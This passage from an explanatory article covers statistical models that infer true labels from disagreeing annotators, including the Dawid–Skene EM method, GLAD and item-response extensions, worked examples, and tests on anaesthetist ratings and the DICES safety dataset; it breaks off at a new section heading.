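# Latent-truth annotator models and statistical tests of a single ground truth

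## Why people give the same item different labels

Latent-truth annotator models are statistical methods for working out the right label for an item when several people have labelled it and disagree. An item can be a comment on a website, a scan, a patient's record or a pair of answers from a chatbot. An annotator is anyone who labels, rates or compares items. Nobody observes the right label directly, so statisticians treat it as a latent variable, which they infer from observed data, here the annotators' answers. The simplest methods, single-truth models, give every item exactly one correct label and count every departure from it as an error. The list of correct labels, one per item, is called an answer key. Researchers have since added tests of whether one answer key can account for a set of labels, and models that give different groups of annotators different keys. They disagree about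 whether a failed test or a stable group of dissenters shows that several answers are legitimate, or only that some items are confusing and some annotators careless or unskilled.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a latent value with a survey question. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours when first asked and four when asked again. The three hours are the latent value, and each report is that value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item, not the person answering.

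Machine learning researchers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement taken at ground level rather than an interpretation of data gathered from a distance. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that people always construct ground truth, even when an instrument takes the measurement. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Its makers labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which ones they were, so some of the poisonous labels reflect caution rather than known toxicity.

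### What averaging keeps and what it drops

Developers train and test AI systems on human labels, and they usually reduce several labels for an item to one by majority vote or averaging. This can work very well when labels differ because of error. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes a livestock competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Emotion labels have no comparable measurement to check them against. If one person reads a statement as gratitude and two read it as approval, a majority vote drops the first answer whether or not it was a mistake.

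The same thing happens in the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two such datasets, in which annotators compared or scored two responses to one prompt. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the split cases and linked more than three quarters of them to matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. That figure rests on their own reading, and three of them agreed only moderately when they classified the same cases separately.

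They also looked at reward models, which learn to score responses as people would and supply the scores used to train the chatbot. One of these, trained on aggregated scores from one to five, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart where they diverged. A chatbot trained on such scores learns the majority's preference almost as if everyone shared it.

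### One vote, four processes

Suppose a hundred annotators read the same comment and judge whether it is insulting. Sixty say yes and forty say no. At least four processes could produce this split.

- A: The correct answer is yes, and each annotator gets it wrong 40% of the time.
- B: Sixty annotators hold one standard of what counts as an insult, and forty hold another. All of them read with care and understand the comment alike.
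- C: The comment has two readings, one insulting and one friendly. Each annotator lands on the insulting one with probability 0.6 each time they look.
- D: Sixty attentive annotators answer yes. The other forty press "no" on every item.

Process A is error, in which the item has a correct label and the annotator misses it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misunderstood instruction or a wrong click. An item's difficulty is how likely annotators are to miss its correct label, so only items with a correct label can be difficult in this sense. For example, annotators may struggle to tell whether a blurred photograph contains a bird, but one of the two labels is correct.

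In process B, pluralism, attentive annotators understand the item the same way but apply different lasting standards, so more than one answer is legitimate. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and both stand by their answers on review.

Process C is ambiguity, where the item or the instruction has more than one reasonable reading, so one careful annotator could defend several labels. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked annotators what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. A reader who thinks it through will infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while one who sticks to the wording will find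 no clear relation. Annotators split on that sentence but all agreed on another that called antibiotics the first-line treatment.

Process D is careless labelling, in which annotators answer without attention to the item, either at random or in a fixed pattern. It can occur in the same dataset as real ambiguity. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which the researchers attribute to the indirect and ironic phrasing of political talk. But agreement also fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and two of the annotators gave the same label in longer and longer unbroken runs. A run of neutral tweets can also produce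 a run of "neutral" labels, but that should lengthen everyone's runs about equally, and the third annotator's rose less consistently. A negative/neutral split in a late batch could therefore come from irony, fatigue or both.

### Why the count cannot decide

Each of the four processes has one adjustable number: the error rate in A, the size of the second camp in B, the chance of the insulting reading in C, and the number of button-pressers in D. Because the vote is also a single number, any of the four can match it exactly, and could have matched 71 to 29 just as well. Process A also assumes that the true label is yes. If it were no and each annotator erred 60% of the time, the expected vote would be the same.

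Adding annotators doesn't reveal why they disagree. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers to their sentences stabilized at about 15 to 20 annotators per sentence, but all four processes predict a stable 60/40 split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work showing that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as ratings accumulate, and that noise alone cannot explain it. Persistence by itself would not rule out noise, because a fixed error rate also produces persistent disagreement. Agreement scores, the usual summary of how often annotators match, don't identify the cause either. According to James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a low score can indicate vague instructions, poor training or a subjective task.

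Chew and colleagues offer a notation that shows what is missing. The label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

$$\mu_j + \delta_{ij}, \quad \beta_j, \quad \rho_i, \quad \sigma_{ijt}$$

The first term, μ, is the answer people share for the item, and δ is the annotator's own lasting departure from it, which is where pluralism would appear. The term β covers problems with the item itself, and Chew and colleagues include both difficulty and ambiguity in it. The term ρ covers an annotator's general tendencies, such as low skill, and σ is the within-annotator noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The subscripts show what data each term requires. Estimating ρ requires labels from the same annotator on several items, and isolating σ requires repeated labels from the same annotator on the same item, so a single vote on a single item is not enough for either.

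### What else could tell them apart

A second item already helps, provided researchers keep track of who answered what. Suppose the second comment is of the same kind, so that each process works on it as it did on the first. Under A and C, an annotator says yes to both with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Under B and D the same forty people break away both times. The expected joint answers of the hundred annotators are then:

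| Process | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| B: two standards | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C: two readings | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| D: forty press "no" | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

So joint answers can separate error from two standards, but two standards and button-pressing produce the same joint answers. The row for A also assumes that all annotators are equally prone to err. Suppose half of them never err, and the other half are novices whom this kind of comment fools 80% of the time. The first vote still splits 60 to 40 on average, but the four joint counts become 52, 8, 8 and 32. These counts are much closer to the row for two standards than to the row for error, although each comment has only one correct answer.

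Items with an obvious answer help identify button-pressers. Forty people with a lenient standard will join everyone else in saying yes to a string of plain abuse, while button-pressers will still press "no". Asking the same annotators about the same comment again helps detect ambiguity, because a person can read an ambiguous comment differently the second time, whereas people with a settled standard mostly repeat their answers. Researchers can also add a line of context that rules out the friendly reading, which should end the split in C but not in B. If they reverse the question to "is this comment acceptable?", the same careless "no" counts as the opposite verdict.

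Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label in a sentence. A month or more later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. Counting each label once per item, the first round had produced 878 labels, and 129 of them were no longer supported by anyone who had given them. After those were removed, the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so annotators stood by a good deal of the variation. They had read one another's arguments by then, so some of the withdrawn labels may reflect changes of mind rather than initial mistakes. Still, the first-round labels alone would not have shown which labels annotators would later defend and which they would withdraw.

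### Misfit is not legitimacy

A fitted model misfits when its predictions differ from the observed labels by more than chance would explain. Misfit of a single-truth model is evidence that one answer key, combined with the kinds of error the model allows, does not reproduce the data. People often also take it as evidence that several answers are legitimate, but a single-truth model can misfit even when only one answer is legitimate. For example, a model with one error rate for everybody cannot reproduce the labels of forty button-pressers or of the fooled novices, and neither group has offered a second legitimate answer.

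If all the annotators share a background, a single answer key may fit their labels well because nobody who would have answered differently took part. Högberg and colleagues mention that researchers aligned a version of GPT-3 using the judgements of 40 contractors, whom the researchers themselves described as clearly unrepresentative of the model's eventual users.

Agreement within stable groups of annotators also needs careful interpretation. Chew and colleagues analysed the *VariErr* judgements and found that certain pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning. They take this as evidence for individual truths, but add that it "does not, by itself, prove epistemic pluralism". Two annotators may share a shortcut, such as looking for words that occur in both sentences, or one group may simply know more than the other. In a case described by Aroyo and Welty, medical experts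 marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew it to be real, while lay annotators saw that the sentence did not state it. Whether the experts were wrong depends on whether the task was about the sentence or about medicine, and no pattern in the labels can show which it was.

### Two traditions

The error tradition grew out of problems where a single truth is hard to doubt. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records, many parts of which are subject to measurement error, and showed how to estimate individual error rates when the patient's true response is unavailable. If two clinicians record incompatible facts about one patient, at least one record is wrong. One expert among many novices may be the only person who is right, so this tradition does not equate truth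 with the majority view, and it estimates error rates to find out whom to trust. As Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, such a model attributes disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguous items. This attribution is built into the model, whatever the data look like.

The other tradition treats variation in labels as information. Aroyo and Welty begin their list of seven myths about annotation with "one truth" and "disagreement is bad". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank accepts that "Does this image contain a bird?" has a single true answer but doubts that "Is this comment toxic?" does. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue for preserving variation as an end in itself. Munir, Mah and colleagues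 (2026) attack the older models most bluntly in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, where they charge that statistical models "misdiagnose pluralism as error". Showing that a model has made this mistake, though, requires an independent way to recognise pluralism, which a vote doesn't provide.

A sensible compromise is to decide task by task whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a difference in perspective. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from counting the name "Susan" in a document to identifying sexist language, and warn that some noise is present even at the subjective end. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that forcing one label on an evaluative question favours whichever group dominates the annotator pool, while modelling perspectives on a factual question may present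 noise as a point of view.

The choice still rests on assumptions that cannot be checked from the 60/40 vote. The error tradition assumes that each item has a correct answer. Plank's notion of variation assumes that people usually give their best judgement, which sets process D aside in advance. Aroyo and Welty screen for bad workers by flagging any annotator who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other annotator. This would catch a lone button-presser but not a group of forty, because the forty would agree with one another on every item.

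## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating true labels and error rates together

Doctors who read the same notes can disagree about whether a patient is fit for a general anaesthetic. Dawid and Skene tried their method on a set of such judgements. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated fitness on a scale from 1 to 4. One of them read all the forms three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings, for a total of 315. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the ratings in full.

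All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients. The anaesthetist who read the forms three times rated 13 patients inconsistently. If each patient belongs in one category, at least 52 of the 315 ratings are wrong, because that many differ from the most common rating for their patient.

Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true categories nor the anaesthetists' error rates, so their method estimates both from the ratings alone. They could have found each anaesthetist's error rates by counting if they had known the true categories, or used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category for each patient if they had known the error rates.

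### Prevalences and confusion matrices

The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The prevalence $p_k$ is the probability that an item's true label is $k$. Annotator $i$'s confusion matrix has entries $\pi^{(i)}_{kl}$, each the probability that the annotator gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. With four categories, each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free numbers, because each of its four rows must sum to one. Five matrices and three free prevalences make 63 unknowns, or one for every five ratings.

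A confusion matrix separates kinds of error that a single accuracy score combines. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted the model to the judgements of five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. The first dentist recognised an estimated 41% of decayed teeth and wrongly found decay in 1% of healthy ones. For the fifth dentist, the estimates were 91% and 31%. The fit used only the X-ray ratings, so an error here means a disagreement with the label the model inferred, which nobody checked against the tooth itself.

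The matrices also handle people who answer "no" to every item. The two rows of such a person's matrix are identical, so their answers don't affect the estimate of any true label. If 90% of comments are harmless, answering "no" to "is this insulting?" is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy score could make the same people look excellent.

To combine the annotators, Dawid and Skene assume conditional independence: given the true label, one annotator's label says nothing about another's. Their probabilities then multiply. If $n^{(i)}_{jl}$ is the number of times annotator $i$ gave label $l$ to item $j$, the likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed labels, is

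$$L=\prod_j \sum_k p_k \prod_i \prod_l \left(\pi^{(i)}_{kl}\right)^{n^{(i)}_{jl}}$$

The products over $i$ and $l$ give the probability of one item's labels if its true label were $k$. The sum over $k$ accounts for the true label being unknown, and the outer product runs over the items. The basic model uses the same confusion matrices for every item with true label $k$, so it can't represent differences in difficulty among those items.

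### One posterior by hand

Suppose Ana gives the correct label with probability 0.9, Ben with probability 0.8 and Cleo with probability 0.6, whichever label is true. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. Ana answers yes, and Ben and Cleo answer no. The odds in favour of yes are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=9\times 0.25\times 0.667=1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.6. Ana's answer outweighs the other two combined because she is right nine times in ten and the other two people are less reliable.

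The 0.6 is the model's confidence about one truth, not an estimate of the share of people who think yes, which is a third among these three. The gap widens as annotators are added. If all hundred annotators in the earlier sixty-to-forty vote on whether a comment is insulting have an accuracy of 0.6, each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each no divides them by the same amount. The final odds are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1, so the model is 99.97% sure of an answer that 60% of people gave. With two hundred annotators and the same split, the odds rise to about 11 million to 1.

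### The EM algorithm

Dawid and Skene look for the prevalences and confusion matrices that make the observed labels most probable. These values have no simple formula because of the sum inside the likelihood, so they use the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the prevalences and confusion matrices. The algorithm needs a rough first guess at the true labels, and the share of votes for each label is usually good enough.

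The E-step takes the current error rates as given and computes the probability $q_{jk}$ that item $j$ has true label $k$. This is the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo in general form:

$$q_{jk}=\frac{p_k \prod_i\prod_l \left(\pi^{(i)}_{kl}\right)^{n^{(i)}_{jl}}}{\sum_{m} p_{m}\prod_i\prod_l \left(\pi^{(i)}_{ml}\right)^{n^{(i)}_{jl}}}$$

The M-step takes those probabilities as given and re-estimates the error rates and prevalences, with $J$ for the number of items:

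$$\pi^{(i)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_j q_{jk}\, n^{(i)}_{jl}}{\sum_{m}\sum_j q_{jk}\, n^{(i)}_{jm}},\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j q_{jk}$$

This is ordinary counting with fractions. If a patient currently has a 62% chance of being in category 2 and a 38% chance of being in category 1, a rating of 2 adds 0.62 to that anaesthetist's tally of correct 2s and 0.38 to the tally of 1s mistaken for 2s. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing.

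A small example shows how the method can overturn a majority. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 items, and their answers agree and differ in exactly the proportions their accuracies predict. All three agree on 44 items. Ana disagrees with the other two on 12, Ben on 14 and Cleo on 30. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the two possible labels are equally likely and that each person is equally accurate on both. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this simplification the one-coin model.

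If EM starts by taking the majority's answer as the truth on every item, Ana appears to be right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Cleo 70%. The E-step then gives Ana a 34% chance of being right when she stands alone, and the next M-step lowers the three accuracies to 86%, 84% and 63%. After five rounds they are 87%, 83% and 60%, and Ana's chance of being right when alone has risen to 47%. The accuracies eventually settle at 90%, 80% and 60%, and her chance settles at 60%. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". Someone who stopped after five rounds would still have the majority's answer on all 12 items where Ana stands alone, because her chance of being right would still be below half.

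Ibrahim and colleagues explain that each round improves the fit, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Where it stops depends on the first guess.

### What makes the error rates recoverable

It may seem odd that anyone can learn Ana's accuracy without a single verified answer. The information lies in how often pairs of annotators agree. Under conditional independence, two people with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree on a yes/no question with probability

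$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(2a-1)(2b-1)\right]$$

Ana and Ben agree on 74 of the 100 items, Ana and Cleo on 58, and Ben and Cleo on 56. If $x=2a-1$, where $a$ is an annotator's accuracy, these counts give $x_A x_B=0.48$, $x_A x_C=0.16$ and $x_B x_C=0.12$. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives $x_A^2=0.64$, so $x_A$ is 0.8. We can therefore calculate without an answer key that Ana's accuracy is 0.9.

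Without Cleo, only the 0.48 remains, and it fits Ana at 0.9 and Ben at 0.8 as well as it fits a flawless Ana and Ben at 0.74. For the same reason, *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers, since error rates can be estimated from three or more independent observers but not from two fallible ones. Three annotators are also needed if each can have a different error rate for each label. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent values, matching the model's seven unknowns (two error rates per person and one prevalence). Two annotators give only three independent values for five unknowns.

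Even with three annotators, two solutions fit the data equally well. The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which would make Ana right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cleo 40%, with every true label reversed. On a four-point scale, the categories can be relabelled in 24 ways, all with the same fit. Swartz and colleagues exclude the alternatives by requiring each annotator to be more likely to give the true category than any particular wrong one, whatever the true category is. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to a statistical programming language, achieves a similar effect with priors (probabilities assumed before seeing the data) that favour annotators who do better than chance. Starting EM from the vote shares also steers it towards the solution in which most people are mostly right. All three methods assume something about the annotators that can't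 be confirmed from the labels.

The model depends even more on conditional independence, which allows agreement to count as evidence of accuracy. Suppose Cleo copies Ben's answer on every item. Ben and Cleo now agree on all 100 items, and each agrees with Ana on 74. The same algebra gives Ben and Cleo an estimated accuracy of 1 and lowers Ana's from 0.9 to 0.74, although Ben still gets a fifth of the items wrong. Even without copying, two people can agree for reasons other than the true label, because they fall for the same trick question or share a standard.

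### How far to trust the probabilities

The hospital data have been refitted several times, which gives a sense of how much the answers depend on the method. Pullin and colleagues did it in two ways. One looks for the single best-fitting set of error rates, much as EM does. The other, sampling, averages over many plausible sets. Both methods also included a weak prior in favour of accurate annotators. For 40 of the 45 patients the sampling results left almost no doubt about the category. Four of the other five patients are listed here:

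| Patient | Three readings by the first anaesthetist | Other four anaesthetists | Best-fitting error rates | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | category 2: 0.98 | category 2: 0.62 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | category 2: 1.00 | category 2: 0.87 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | category 3: 1.00 | category 3: 0.78 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | category 2: 1.00 | category 2: 0.70 |

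The best-fitting rates produce far too much certainty. Pullin and colleagues attribute this to the method not accounting for uncertainty in the error rates. They also note that plain EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a label has an estimated probability of 0 under some category, a single such label rules out that category, whatever the other six ratings are.

The 1979 maximum-likelihood results, for example, put patient 36 in category 4 with a probability of 1.00, although four of the seven ratings were 3. Swartz and colleagues tried six combinations of prior and constraint, and all of them favoured category 3, with probabilities from 0.60 to 0.98. They add that Dawid and Skene had warned about local maxima. With so few ratings per unknown, the choice of prior can determine the diagnosis. For patient 3, the 1979 estimate was category 2 with certainty, while the six later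 analyses gave category 1 probabilities from 0.11 to 0.57.

The results for patient 12 show a different weakness, which is that the model treats repeated ratings by the same anaesthetist as independent evidence. Four of the five anaesthetists gave this patient a 3 or a 4, yet every fit in the table gives category 2 the highest probability, because the first anaesthetist rated the patient 2 three times. With the average error rates from the sampling fit, the E-step formula gives odds of roughly 50 to 1 for category 2 over category 3. Counting the first anaesthetist's rating only once changes the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of category 3. If that anaesthetist had formed a wrong view of the form and kept it, the second and third readings would repeat the mistake and add no information. Pullin and colleagues, like Dawid and Skene, leave the effect of time on these repeated readings out of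 the model.

When each annotator has labelled only a few items, statisticians can cut the number of unknowns. The one-coin model gives each annotator a single accuracy instead of a full matrix of error rates. If those accuracies are equal and above chance, and all labels are equally common, the most probable answer is the one with the most votes. A hierarchical version keeps the full matrix for each annotator but pulls the matrices towards a common average, so the estimates for someone with little data rely more on everyone else's. Both versions make the estimates steadier, but they still assume one true label per item.

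### When a minority applies another standard

Now suppose that assumption is false. Out of 100 comments, most annotators find 50 insulting, and a minority with a stricter standard finds those 50 and 20 more insulting. Everyone applies their own standard without error. If the single answer key follows the majority, each member of the minority matches it on 80 comments and is scored as 80% accurate, even though they made no mistakes.

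The minority's confusion matrix shows where their supposed errors fall. The row for comments that the key lists as insulting is 100% "insulting". The row for the 50 comments listed as harmless is 60% "harmless" and 40% "insulting". A less skilled annotator who mistook two in five harmless comments for insults would have the same matrix.

The model also applies the minority's low score to comments that both groups judge by the same standard. A minority member always calls a comment "insulting" if it is insulting by the key, and does so 40% of the time if it isn't, so this verdict raises the odds that the comment is insulting by a factor of only 2.5.

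Unskilled annotators and annotators with the stricter standard differ in how often they misjudge the same comments. If ten unskilled annotators each had a 40% error rate and erred independently, all ten would misjudge a given harmless comment about once in 10,000 times. Ten annotators with the stricter standard all misjudge the same 20 out of 50 harmless comments. Checks of fit can detect these shared errors, but a comment that misleads all ten unskilled annotators would produce them too.

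The hospital data contain a possible case of this kind. Of the patients whom the first anaesthetist rated 2 on all three readings, the second rated seven as 3 and only one lower than 2. In the sampling fit, the second anaesthetist has an estimated 31% chance of rating a true 2 as a 3. This could reflect a weakness in reading the forms or a settled view about where category 3 begins. The model counts both as error, and we can't tell which it was because the data for the 45 forms include ratings but no reasons.

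### The test on DICES

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the model to DICES, a collection of conversations with AI systems that large pools of annotators rated for safety. The existence of a single true label is much easier to doubt in this dataset. Kohli wanted training labels that preserve how annotators split, and asked whether the Dawid–Skene probabilities would do that.

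The test used two parts of the collection, both with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". In DICES-990, 172 annotators each rated some of the conversations, with 58 to 75 ratings per conversation. In DICES-350, 123 annotators rated nearly all of them, with 104 to 123 ratings per conversation. Testing on both parts reduces the risk that any failure is due to gaps in the data. Kohli drew 3, 5, 10 or 20 annotators per conversation, repeated each draw five times, and ran EM for up to 200 rounds. Kohli then compared the results with plain vote shares from the same draws, using the vote share among all the annotators as the target.

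Three measures show how close each method came. KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measure how far apart two distributions are, so lower is better. KL can become very large when a method assigns almost no probability to an answer that people gave, while JS has an upper limit. The entropy correlation measures how well a method identifies the conversations people disagreed about most, so higher is better.

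| Data | Annotators drawn | KL: vote shares | KL: Dawid–Skene | JS: vote shares | JS: Dawid–Skene | Entropy correlation: vote shares | Entropy correlation: Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| DICES-990 | 5 | 1.05 | 2.96 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| DICES-990 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.72 | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| DICES-990 | 20 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
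| DICES-350 | 3 | 2.23 | 5.04 | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| DICES-350 | 5 | 1.12 | 4.93 | 0.032 | 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| DICES-350 | 10 | 0.32 | 4.29 | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| DICES-350 | 20 | 0.06 | 3.23 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The Dawid–Skene labels did worse on every measure at every size. The model gave one label a probability above 0.99 for 92% of conversations in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350. In DICES-990, the JS distance grew as annotators were added, as one would expect if extra votes push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 while the true split stays the same.

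According to the estimated confusion matrices, annotators chose "unsafe" 78% to 83% of the time when that was the inferred truth. When the inferred truth was "safe", they chose "safe" only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli interprets this as legitimate disagreement that has been modelled as incompetence.

With enough annotators, the model can give a near-certain answer even when each annotator performs close to chance. Suppose 70 annotators all recognise a safe conversation 55% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. If 32 of them say "safe" and 38 say "unsafe", the odds are more than 30,000 to 1 that the conversation is safe, even though most annotators said "unsafe". A "safe" vote is stronger evidence because these annotators call an unsafe conversation safe only 20% of the time, but call a safe one unsafe 45% of the time.

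Kohli's first caveat is that the target was the raw vote share, so the comparison penalises the model if it recovers a truer signal. The hundred annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 also produced a probability close to 1 from a 60/40 vote, and there every "no" was a mistake. Dawid–Skene labels would therefore differ greatly from the vote shares whatever had caused the split. The test is good evidence that these probabilities shouldn't be used to represent the spread of opinion, but it doesn't show whether the opinions in DICES were legitimate.

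The result also might not hold for other versions of the model or other tasks. Kohli used the simplest version. Later versions can represent subgroups of annotators, although the ones Kohli has in mind still give each item one true class. With only two labels, the confusion matrices also can't show many distinct patterns of error, so a task with more categories might give a different result.

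## Item difficulty, personal thresholds and guessing in single-truth models

The Dawid–Skene model doesn't distinguish among the comments that the answer key lists as harmless, so it can't explain why the stricter minority's supposed errors all fall on the same 20 comments. Statisticians have extended the model in several ways that can account for such patterns while keeping one truth per item. These extensions show how much disagreement a model can explain without a second answer key.

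### Difficulty and ability

GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each annotator an ability and each item an easiness. With two possible labels, annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

The ability $\alpha_i$ can be any number. At zero the annotator's answers carry no information, and below zero the annotator tends to give the wrong label, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions. The easiness $\beta_j$ is always positive, and as it approaches zero even the best annotator's accuracy falls towards 50%. An annotator with ability 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with easiness 2 and 60% on an item with easiness 0.2. An annotator with ability 0.5 is right 73% and 52% of the time on the same two items.

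GLAD can explain why the same people agree on one item and disagree on another. Whitehill and colleagues describe the hardest possible item as "very ambiguous", but the model has no separate term for ambiguity. A comment with two reasonable readings gets the same low easiness as a blurred photograph, and the model still infers one true label for it.

In one of their simulations, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images. Everyone was right on the easy half. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but then the majority would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was probably the reverse.) Dawid–Skene does worse than GLAD because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and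 hard images. Bad annotators are right 77% of the time overall, so it gives a good annotator's vote only about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, the vote should have about 18 times the weight.

GLAD also did better than majority vote on real labels for 160 photographs of smiles. Annotators judged whether each smile involved a muscle around the eyes, which is a physical fact, though hard to see. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. GLAD's formula is less suitable when there are more than two labels. As Li, Ling and colleagues (2020) point out in *GPM*, accuracy on a very hard item should then fall to that of a blind guess, which is 20% with five labels, but in GLAD it falls only to 50%.

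### Item-response models

Examiners use item-response models to score tests whose correct answers they know. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, adapt these models to yes/no labels whose correct answers nobody knows. In their full model, annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly with probability

$$g_j+(1-g_j)\,\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(s_j(\alpha_i^{k}-d_j)\right),\qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

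Each annotator has two abilities, a sensitivity that applies when the true label is "yes" and a specificity that applies when it is "no". The superscript $k$ shows which one applies. The other three parameters belong to the item.

The one-parameter version uses only the difficulty $d_j$, with $s_j$ fixed at 1 and $g_j$ at 0. Because the model subtracts difficulty from ability, accuracy can fall below one half on a hard enough item, which GLAD doesn't allow for anyone with positive ability. An annotator with ability 1 gets an item of difficulty 3 right only 12% of the time. The model can therefore account for trick questions, which most people get wrong. It can also fit any split of votes on a single item by adjusting the difficulty.

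The two-parameter version adds discrimination, $s_j$, which controls how sharply accuracy rises with ability. If one annotator's ability is 1 above an item's difficulty and another's is 1 below it, they are right 57% and 43% of the time when the discrimination is 0.3, and 95% and 5% of the time when it is 3. An item with high discrimination therefore separates annotators almost cleanly into those above its difficulty and those below it.

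The three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter, $g_j$, which sets the minimum accuracy. If $g_j = 0.5$, annotators still have a 50% chance of answering correctly on an item far beyond their ability. Without any of the three item parameters, the formula reduces to the Dawid–Skene model for two labels.

With these parameters, a single answer key can reproduce both the majority's standard and the stricter minority's almost perfectly. Suppose the majority has a specificity of 4 and the minority 0, and both have a sensitivity of 4. Let the 20 disputed comments have a difficulty of 2 and the other 80 a difficulty of −3, with a discrimination of 3 throughout. The majority then calls a disputed comment harmless 99.8% of the time and the minority 0.2% of the time, while both groups almost always match the key on the other comments. Under this model, the minority appears to be bad at recognising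 a particular kind of harmless comment.

The same construction works for any two groups that answer yes/no questions by fixed standards. The modeller takes one group's answers as the key and treats every item that the other group answers differently as hard. The fact that a single-truth model fits well is therefore not evidence that only one answer is legitimate. In practice, a fitted model may reproduce the split less sharply, because Han and colleagues use priors that favour discriminations near 1 and moderate difficulties.

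A single answer key can't fit three groups if each group is the only one to flag a particular kind of comment, however difficult the comments are. The group that flags a kind must have the highest sensitivity if the correct label is "yes", or the lowest specificity if it is "no". Only one group can hold each of those positions, so the third group's comments don't fit.

### Two annotators and a comment rated 3.4

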